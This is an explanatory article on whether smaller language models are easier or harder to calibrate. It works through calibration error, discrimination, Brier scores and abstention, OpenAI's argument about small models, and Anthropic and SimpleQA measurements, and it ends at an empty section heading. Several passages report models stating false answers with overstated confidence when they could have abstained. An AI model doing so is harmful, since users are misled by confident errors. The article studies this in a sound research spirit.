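# Is a smaller language model easier or harder to make calibrated?

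## What calibration, discrimination and abstention mean

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence implies. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether calibration is easier for a small model or a large one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that it is easier for a small model, because a model with no knowledge of a subject can simply say "I don't know". Other researchers find small models overconfident and bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to papers measuring calibration in different ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite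 orders.

### Small models, base models and assistants

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that size matters because larger models tend to produce better output, and because size determines how much computing power and memory a model needs. At 32 bits per parameter, 10 billion parameters take up 40 gigabytes.

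There is no agreed cutoff between small and large models. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of models running inside a phone app, sets it at 3 billion parameters. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about 20 billion, and *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites work that goes up to roughly 30 billion. Here, a small model means one with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer. The sizes of many commercial models are undisclosed. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) lists GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with a question mark for size, so "mini" in a product's name is weak evidence about how big the model is. The cleaner comparisons use open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which come in several published sizes.

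Calibration can also depend on the stage of training. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next word in a large body of text, without labels marking which statements are true. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example conversations and reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly scored answers more likely. This can change the model's confidence as well as its style. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback may harm the calibration of a model's output probabilities. A result for a 7-billion-parameter base model may therefore not hold for an assistant built from it.

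### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. One is to read its token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and at each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 when asked for the capital of Australia, that number can serve as its confidence. The method suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, the probabilities are harder to interpret because they are spread over different wordings of the same answer, and because a token can be likely for grammatical reasons unrelated to whether the answer is true.

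A common way to avoid this problem is P(True). *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) uses it on models from 3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model answers a question, then receives its own answer and judges whether it is correct, replying with one letter for yes or another for no. The confidence is the probability of the "yes" letter divided by the sum of both letters' probabilities. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.

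The alternative is verbalised confidence, where the model writes out a number. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked each model for an answer letter and a whole-number score, then divided the score by 100. This works through any text interface, including those that hide the token probabilities. But the number is generated text and need not agree with those probabilities. Yang, Tsai and Yamada also compared 17 ways of asking for it and found that its reliability depended strongly on which one they used. So one paper can find small models well calibrated by token probability while another finds them badly calibrated by verbalised confidence, and both can be right.

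### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model S gets 10 right and assigns 10% confidence to every answer. Model L gets 50 right. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are correct, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are correct.

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*, the probability that an answer given with confidence *c* is correct equals *c*. The usual yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

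$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k} w_k\,\lvert q_k-p_k\rvert$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of all answers that fall in group *k*, $q_k$ is the share of those that are correct, and $p_k$ is their average confidence. Model S has one group, so its ECE is |0.10 − 0.10| = 0. Model L has two groups, and its ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.10 − 0.10| = 0, so both models are perfectly calibrated.

ECE changes with the choice of groups (Shen uses 10; Yang, Tsai and Yamada use 20), and overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. A more serious problem is that model S gets a perfect ECE. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model which always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated while giving no hint of which answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this missing ability discrimination, meaning how well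 confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Model L's 50 correct and 50 wrong answers form 2,500 pairs. In 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, the correct answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 10%. Another 450 pairs are ties (45 × 5 at the 90% level and 5 × 45 at the 10% level), and in the remaining 25 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Model L's AUROC is therefore (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90. Model S has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

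AUROC does not depend on the scale of the stated confidences. Model L could halve every number it states and still score 0.90. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for that reason, since stated confidences are often on the wrong scale. Kapikiran and colleagues call the same quantity "Calibration-AUC", so when they report that calibration holds steady across model sizes, they mean the ranking of answers, not ECE.

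The Brier score tries to capture both properties at once. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. For model S, the 10 right answers each cost (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the 90 wrong ones each cost 0.10² = 0.01:

$$\text{Brier}_S=\frac{10\times0.81+90\times0.01}{100}=0.09$$

For model L, the 90 answers on which confidence pointed the right way (45 right at 90%, 45 wrong at 10%) cost 0.01 each, and the other 10 cost 0.81 each:

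$$\text{Brier}_L=\frac{90\times0.01+10\times0.81}{100}=0.09$$

The scores are identical, which is odd for two models so different. Some algebra shows why. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in steps. In a group where the model states *p* and a share *q* of the answers is correct, the average squared error is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$. The first piece is miscalibration. The second remains even when *p* equals *q*, because each answer is simply right or wrong. Averaging over all groups, and writing $\bar{y}$ for the model's overall accuracy, splits that second piece in two:

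$$\text{Brier}=C-R+U$$

Here *C* is the calibration error, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. *R* is called resolution and equals $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2$. *U* is the base-rate uncertainty, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies this 1973 formula by Allan Murphy to language models' reports about themselves, and describes ECE as the absolute-value counterpart of the calibration term. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, so it rewards a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy. It peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as its accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

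The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 for model S and 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09 for model L. Model S scores low because it fails predictably. Model L matches that score by separating its correct answers from its wrong ones well, on a test where its successes are much harder to predict from its overall accuracy alone.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing Brier scores across different populations and against taking a low score as a sign of good calibration. Hoessly discusses clinical forecasts, where two forecasters at least predict outcomes for the same patients. Comparing language models is difficult even on a single test, because each model predicts its own success, and weak and strong models succeed at different rates. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) accordingly treats the score's uncertainty term as comparable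 only within one model and one dataset. Splitting the score into its terms showed that a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) had almost no calibration error and better resolution than the same models' verbalised confidence, which was overconfident and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

Brier skill removes the advantage that model S gets from its low accuracy. It compares a model with a forecaster that always states the model's average accuracy, the "lazy" approach in the words of *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025). That forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is just the base-rate uncertainty:

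$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{Brier}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{calibration error}}{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

Model S has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0, and model L has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. A negative skill means that a model's confidence is worse than the lazy forecast.

A model can have a skill of 0 without being defective. Hoessly points out that even perfect forecasts score close to the lazy one when the true chances all lie near the average. If every question were a blind pick among ten options, 10% would be the only correct confidence for model S to state, and no answer would be more likely to be right than another. On a test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar material, stating 10% every time would mean that the model could not tell the two apart.

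### Three things "easier to calibrate" can mean

The claim that a small model is easier to calibrate can mean that it reaches a lower calibration error, that its confidence discriminates better, or that it decides better when to abstain.

Abstention means declining to answer, which adds a third outcome to right and wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini was slightly more accurate over all questions, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

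A model needs a confidence threshold *t* to decide when to abstain. Answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above *t*, which depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal model as one that answers when its confidence reaches a threshold the user has chosen and abstains otherwise. The table applies a 50% threshold to models S and L, and to a version of each that overstates its confidence.

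| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Skill | Result when t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (states 10% throughout) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 | 100 abstentions |
| L (states 90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 abstentions |
| S, but stating 90% throughout | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | −7.1 | 10 right, 90 wrong |
| L, but stating 100% or 80% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.34 | −0.36 | 50 right, 50 wrong |

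Plain S has a far better ECE than inflated L but a worse AUROC. Real models can have negative skill too, and large ones can do badly on similar comparisons. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and several had a worse Brier score than a "calibrated-random" baseline.

Calibration error is the easiest of these faults to fix. Given some graded answers, a developer can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Shen did this with 200 questions per test, using a method called Platt scaling. Gemma3-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, got 25.5% of a set of grade-school science questions right. Scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC stayed at 0.516. Shen proves that a conversion that always maps higher confidence to higher confidence cannot change the order of the answers, so it cannot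 change AUROC. The same method would turn inflated L back into L and inflated S back into S, but S's confidence, though calibrated, would still not help a user judge whether a particular answer is right.

A model that discriminates poorly between its correct and incorrect answers has to withhold many correct ones to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85, and simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only when AUROC was 0.95 or higher.

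Good decisions about abstaining require less than full calibration, and sometimes very little. At a threshold of 50%, confidence only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. If model S stated 30% confidence on every question, its ECE would be 0.20, but it would still abstain on exactly the same questions as before. At a threshold of 20%, this overconfident version would answer all 100 questions and get 90 wrong, while the calibrated version would still abstain on all of them. Abstaining on every question is the best policy available to model S at either threshold, although it also withholds the 10 answers that would have been right.

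## The case that a smaller model has it easier

OpenAI argued in a post of 5 September 2025 that it "can be easier for a small model to know its limits". For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be. OpenAI was responding to the claim that only larger models can be intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. OpenAI also said that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, and referred readers to the accompanying research paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang for the reason.

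This claim is modest, since "can be easier" means only that such cases exist, not that small models are usually better calibrated. The post gives no measurements comparing small models with large ones, and it lists the "limited thinking abilities of small models" among the reasons accuracy stays below 100% on hard tests. The small model in the argument gets fewer answers right, but it can be easier to calibrate because it has less to work out about when it will be wrong.

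A program can avoid hallucinating without much intelligence. OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes one made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Large models can still hallucinate. The paper also reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters. Asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

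However, the database has the advantage that a lookup fails when the answer is missing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply whether or not it has learned anything about the subject, so it needs a separate signal to detect when it lacks the relevant information.

### What the Māori example assumes

For the small model to have the easier task, three things must be true:

1. Its ignorance of Māori is total, so that it would get practically every question wrong.
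2. It can recognise that a question is in Māori, and that Māori is a language it does not know.
3. It is disposed to abstain when it recognises such a question, and does not guess.

A small model that can't answer any Māori questions can follow a single rule, "abstain in Māori", without judging each question. It only has to tell Māori from the subjects it knows. Suppose a larger model could answer 40 out of 100 Māori questions correctly. If it abstains on all of them, it withholds 40 right answers, and if it attempts all of them, it gives 60 wrong ones. To do better, it must discriminate between the questions it can answer and those it can't.

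Recognizing total ignorance of a language is harder than the example suggests. Identifying a language takes far less knowledge than understanding it, but it does take some, and a model that had seen no Māori in training might fail to identify it. The model also has to associate Māori with its own inability to understand it. Its pretraining text helps little with this, because people wrote most of that text before the model existed and without its abilities in mind.

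### δ, the paper's measure of calibration

The Māori example appears only in the post, not in the paper or the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Neither version includes the claim that calibration is easier for small models, but both contain the mathematics behind the remark about computation.

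The authors treat a language model as a probability distribution $\hat p$ over a finite set of plausible texts. Some of the texts are valid and the rest, the set *E*, are errors. The training data follow another distribution, *p*, which the authors assume to be free of errors. They then take the set *A* of all texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

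$$\delta=\lvert\hat p(A)-p(A)\rvert,\qquad A=\{x:\hat p(x)>1/|E|\}$$

Here $\hat p(A)$ is the chance that the model generates a text from *A*, and $p(A)$ is the share of the training distribution that falls in *A*. If the texts in *A* make up 60% of the model's output but 50% of the training data, δ is 0.10. An auditor can estimate δ without knowing which texts are true, by drawing one sample from the training data and another from the model and comparing the share of texts above the threshold in each.

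The paper explains the link to calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast of rain matches how often it rains. A stricter one is that the two also match on the days when the forecast exceeded some level *t*. The strictest is full calibration, which requires a match at every forecast level and was set out by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982. δ corresponds to the middle requirement at one value of *t*.

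OpenAI acknowledges that this makes δ weaker than ECE, which covers the whole range of confidence. Errors inside *A* can cancel out. Suppose 10% of the training texts open with "Hello" and 70% with "Hi", while a model produces "Hello" 50% of the time and "Hi" 30%. If only these two greetings are above the threshold, δ is |0.80 − 0.80| = 0, even though each probability is wrong by 40 percentage points. δ also compares the model's text with its training text, whereas ECE compares confidence with accuracy.

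### Perfect calibration with no knowledge

A model can reach δ = 0 without knowing anything about the language, by giving every text the same probability. For example, a question about one person's birthday has 365 possible replies, of which 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so *A* is empty, both probabilities are zero and δ = 0. With any other threshold, δ is still 0, because *A* contains either no dates or all of them. The model still names the wrong date 364 times out of 365.

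An appendix to the paper comes closest to supporting the claim about computation. Its example is questions of the form "What is the decryption of *h*?", where *h* is a message in a secure code. Without the key, no efficient program can find the message more often than chance allows. But a program that gives every possible message the same probability has δ = 0, and it needs almost no computation. So on some tasks calibration, in this weak sense, is easy even though no efficient program can be accurate. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* no longer includes the decryption example, although the *Nature* article keeps the point about equal probabilities.

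Vempala generalized the idea in a talk published in December 2025, calling this kind of calibration "a weak form of accuracy" that any coarsening of the true distribution has. Coarsening a distribution means sorting the replies into groups and spreading each group's total probability evenly within it. Suppose four replies occur in the training data 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model that has learned only the combined totals for the first two and the last two would give them 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. A model that has learned nothing would give each 25%. Both models have δ = 0 at every threshold, as does a model that has learned the exact frequencies.

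The example is good support for the view that a small model need not be worse calibrated than a large one, since coarse and fine knowledge can both give a perfect δ. It does not show that the small model's task is easier, because all three models are tied.

### Why training should keep δ small

So far this shows only that calibrated models of every level of knowledge exist. The authors also argue that ordinary pretraining tends to produce them. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the texts that occur in the data:

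$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

Now multiply the probability of every text in *A* by a factor *s*, leave the other texts alone, and divide everything by the new total, $s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)$, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. A share $p(A)$ of the training texts gains from the multiplication, and all of them bear the division. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)=\mathcal{L}(\hat p)-p(A)\log s+\log\bigl(s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

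Its slope at *s* = 1, where nothing has yet changed, is

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

The size of that slope is δ. If δ is not zero, moving *s* slightly above or below 1 reduces the loss, so the model was not at a minimum. If *A* makes up 60% of the model's output and 50% of the data, setting *s* to 2/3 lowers *A*'s share of the output to 50% and cuts the loss by about 0.02. If training runs until no such gains remain, δ should be close to zero.

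The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to carry out the rescaling, at least approximately, and this condition matters for small models. Rescaling one-word replies means shifting a few probabilities, but with longer texts the network has to adjust the probability of each early word according to how likely that opening is to end in *A*, which is a more complicated function to learn. OpenAI does not estimate how many parameters this takes.

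The *Nature* article cites *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which studies yes-or-no predictions, for the general claim that minimising a loss produces calibration. A loss is proper if stating the true probability minimises it. Cross-entropy and the squared error used in the Brier score are both proper. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no conversion of its stated probabilities into other probabilities would lower a proper loss. A calibrated predictor can therefore be far from the best possible one. A version of the result for real networks considers only smooth conversions and guarantees a small calibration error if they could lower the loss only slightly.

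They also give an example where this fails. Two outcomes, 0 and 1, are equally common. An input *x* is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 when the outcome is 0, and between −1 and 3 when it is 1. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 when *x* is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, which misses these steps and is badly miscalibrated. A predictor that ignores *x* and always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but training moves away from it because the curve has a lower loss.

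This is close to the Māori argument, since the predictor with no information is calibrated and the one with partial information is not. But the miscalibration comes from the model being inflexible, and a small network is more likely than a large one to be inflexible. Błasiok and colleagues expect modern networks to avoid the problem because a few extra layers can represent the necessary conversion, but they offer this as a heuristic. They also find no simple trend with size in earlier work on image classifiers. Small early networks were well calibrated, a later generation of larger ones was not, and the newest are again. They attribute the middle generation's poor calibration to training that fitted small datasets too exactly.

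δ is also a poor measure of calibration in Māori because, for models that answer prompts, it is an average over all prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is in Māori, a model's behaviour on those prompts can change δ by at most 0.0001. The pressure that training puts on δ therefore does almost nothing to make a model calibrated in Māori, and rare subjects like this are where a small model is most likely to know nothing.

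### Calibrated guessing and honest abstention

A model with δ = 0 does not necessarily say "I don't know". The paper's main theorem in fact implies that calibration in this sense leads to errors:

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here *V* is the set of valid texts. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the texts are valid training examples and half are random errors. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|. The birthday model with no information classifies every date as invalid, so it misclassifies half the test. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 1 − 1/364 on its error rate, and the true rate, 364/365, is barely higher. A model that cannot tell valid texts from errors must make mistakes if its δ is small.

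*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already noted that post-training reduces hallucination but somewhat worsens calibration. The *Nature* article puts it more bluntly: "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

A proof in the paper constructs an efficient learner that has δ = 0 at every threshold. It memorises each fact in its training data and records which questions it has seen answered, so it can identify every gap in its knowledge. Even so, it abstains on unseen questions only at the rate found in the training data. Suppose that 80% of the replies to birthday questions in the data are dates and 20% are "I don't know". Given an unfamiliar name, the learner abstains 20% of the time and otherwise picks a date at random, so it is wrong about 79.8% of the time.

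A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply that makes up only 20% of the data, so its δ is 0.80. By the paper's measure, then, the small model in the Māori example would be badly calibrated on those questions unless the answers to them in its training data were also "I don't know". The post uses "calibrated" in the everyday sense of knowing one's limits, while the result it cites is about matching the distribution of training text.

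The two can be reconciled. The birthday model that knows nothing correctly gives its top date a probability of only 1/365. A separate rule, "abstain if no reply reaches 50%", would make this model always abstain instead of guessing. Vempala calls abstaining below a target confidence "behavioral calibration" and treats it as a goal for post-training. On this reading, the small model doesn't need to identify the language or know facts about itself. It only has to spread out its probabilities when it is ignorant, and the rule then makes it abstain.

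The paper proves that zero δ requires no knowledge, that δ equals the slope of the loss, and that an efficient calibrated learner exists for arbitrary facts. It does not prove any of the three premises. It assumes total ignorance, which it represents with secure codes and unseen questions. The learner has recognition only because it is constructed with a perfect record, and the proof does not show that a neural network's probabilities spread out in the same way on an unfamiliar subject.

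Kalai and colleagues argue that current models tend to lack the disposition to abstain because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". In November 2025 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion. This weakens the premise that small models, as released, are disposed to abstain. It also supports the post's broader point, since these three models failed to abstain despite their size.

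### Why partial knowledge may be hardest

The Māori example is an extreme case of a more general idea, that confidence is easy to set when a model knows nothing or everything about a subject and hard in between. If this is right, the difficulty rises as a model begins to learn a subject, peaks somewhere in the middle and then falls, so it does not simply increase or decrease with model size.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones must either answer all 100 questions on a subject or abstain on all of them. The table compares the score from the better of those two policies with the score of a model that can identify exactly which of its answers are right.

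| Answers it would get right, out of 100 | Best score treating all alike | Score with perfect discrimination | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (abstain) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (abstain) | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 (either) | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 80 (answer) | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 (answer) | 100 | 0 |

A model that gets every question wrong loses no points by being unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The loss is largest for a model whose accuracy equals the confidence threshold for answering. At a threshold of 50%, that model gets half the questions right. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right would score 90 − 90 = 0 by answering everything, when it could have scored 90 by answering only the questions it gets right. When the penalty for errors is high, the loss is therefore largest for a model that already answers most questions correctly.

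A low ECE is easier to reach, since a model only has to state its average accuracy on the subject, as model S did. That average is also easier to estimate when it is close to 0% or 100%. For a standard error of 5 percentage points, you need 100 graded answers if the true accuracy is 50%, but only 19 if it is 5%.

On this account, which of two models has the advantage can depend on the subject. If a small model can't answer any questions on a test in Māori and a large one can answer half, deciding whether to answer is easier for the small one. On common facts in English, the small model may be able to answer half the questions and the large one nearly all of them, which makes the decision easier for the large one. OpenAI's argument establishes at most the Māori case.

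The figures for points lost are also a worst case, because they assume that a model with partial knowledge can't distinguish the answers it has learned from those it hasn't. A model that has learned half the answers may have some ability to do this, and the greater that ability, the lower and flatter the peak in points lost.

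## The case that a smaller model has it harder

A model that has learned half the facts about a subject can still avoid most errors if it can tell which half. People who think smaller models are harder to calibrate infer from experiments that this ability, like other capabilities, is weaker in smaller models. On this view, a small model knows fewer facts and is also worse at noticing which ones it lacks. This is a milder version of the claim OpenAI set out to rebut, that only large models can avoid hallucinating, though some of the support for it comes from OpenAI's own research.

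### Why a weak model must make more errors

The theorem in the previous section ties a model's error rate to how badly its probabilities separate valid texts from random errors. OpenAI also derives a version for poor models. It covers a whole family of models, meaning everything a given network can become as its parameters vary. Write opt(*G*) for the lowest misclassification rate that any member of the family can reach, with the best choice of threshold. Then every member satisfies

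$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{opt}(G)-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

Here $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and wrong replies to prompt *c*. The derivation takes one step. A model's misclassification rate can't be lower than opt(*G*), the lowest rate in its family, so opt(*G*) can replace the model's own rate.

A larger network can usually compute whatever a smaller one can, and more, so its opt(*G*) is the same or lower. Suppose the best possible misclassification rate is 20% for a family of small models and 5% for a family of large ones, and that wrong replies vastly outnumber valid ones, so the middle term is negligible. With δ = 0, a small model must then be wrong at least 40% of the time and a large one at least 10%. These are only lower bounds, so the large model might do no better in practice, but the small one can get below 40% only if its δ rises.

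The paper's example is the trigram model, which was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities for both. If the prompts are equally common, it is wrong half the time whatever those probabilities are.

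If the trigram model gives each ending 50%, however, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time. Its δ is then 0. The bound therefore concerns errors rather than calibration itself. Like model S, the trigram model lacks discrimination.

A weak model can escape the general bound by always abstaining, since its δ is then large. On a multiple-choice test with one right answer and no option to abstain, it cannot. The bound there has no calibration term:

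$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(G)$$

*C* is the number of choices. For the trigram model *C* is 2 and opt(*G*) is 1/2, which gives the error rate of 1/2 found above.

A "poor" model is not always a small one. DeepSeek-V3 is large, but when the researchers asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. OpenAI treats this failure as a case of a poor model. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. The paper works out opt(*G*) for trigram models but not for any modern network, so it doesn't estimate how much a small language model loses. Experiments would also be needed to show whether a model that is bad at separating valid texts from random errors is also bad at judging its own answers.

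### Self-evaluation from 800 million to 52 billion parameters

In the classic experiments, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The four models came from one series with a common training set-up, so this is a cleaner comparison of sizes than most later comparisons that use commercial models.

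The researchers began with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and measured the probability the models gave each option's letter. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the models grew, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across tasks, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so the models were not simply better calibrated on easy tasks. But accuracy and calibration both got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Choosing that option means rejecting every named answer, which is closer to recognising a gap in one's knowledge than picking the most likely letter is.

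Kadavath and colleagues also tested models on open-ended tasks, including trivia, arithmetic and short programs, using P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Judging its own answer is harder for a model than judging someone else's, because it tends to rate its own output as plausible. Larger models did it better. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that on these tasks the ability to verify answers improves faster with size than the ability to produce them. If they are right, a larger model both stores more facts and checks its answers better, and shrinking it would damage the checking more than the answering.

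The models were base models from 2022, and the results were best when the prompt contained solved examples. The main result for the 52-billion-parameter model used 20. Without examples, the models' self-evaluations were less well calibrated, and ordinary users don't include solved examples with their questions.

### Stated confidence on obscure questions

Two years later, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a comparable test for assistants. It has 4,326 questions with short, undisputed answers, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. Most of those responses came from versions of GPT-4.

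The researchers measured calibration in two ways. They asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. By both measures, GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being right. All four models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. The researchers reported calibration curves but no ECE, so the results show which models were better calibrated but not by how much.

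The ordinary test results are just as informative.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.0% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 11.3% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 38.8% |

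The Māori example implies that GPT-4o mini should have had an easy task, because it could answer so few of the questions correctly that "I don't know" was nearly always the best reply. Yet it gave that reply less than 1% of the time.

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its series, is a counterexample. It abstained on three quarters of the questions and gave about half as many wrong answers as Claude 3 Opus, the largest. So a smaller model can be more cautious than a larger one, and GPT-4o mini's behaviour is probably due in large part to how OpenAI trained it. But Haiku's caution was not very precise, because it was wrong about four times out of five when it did answer.

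None of the companies disclosed these models' sizes, so the comparison relies on product names to tell which model is smaller. Accuracy also differs greatly within each pair. To be calibrated, GPT-4o mini would have had to state an average confidence of about 9%, and that alone may explain part of its disadvantage. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions because of wrong labels, an uneven spread of topics and near-duplicates. Faults on that scale are too small to explain a gap between 8.6% and 38.2%.

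### Calibration error within model families

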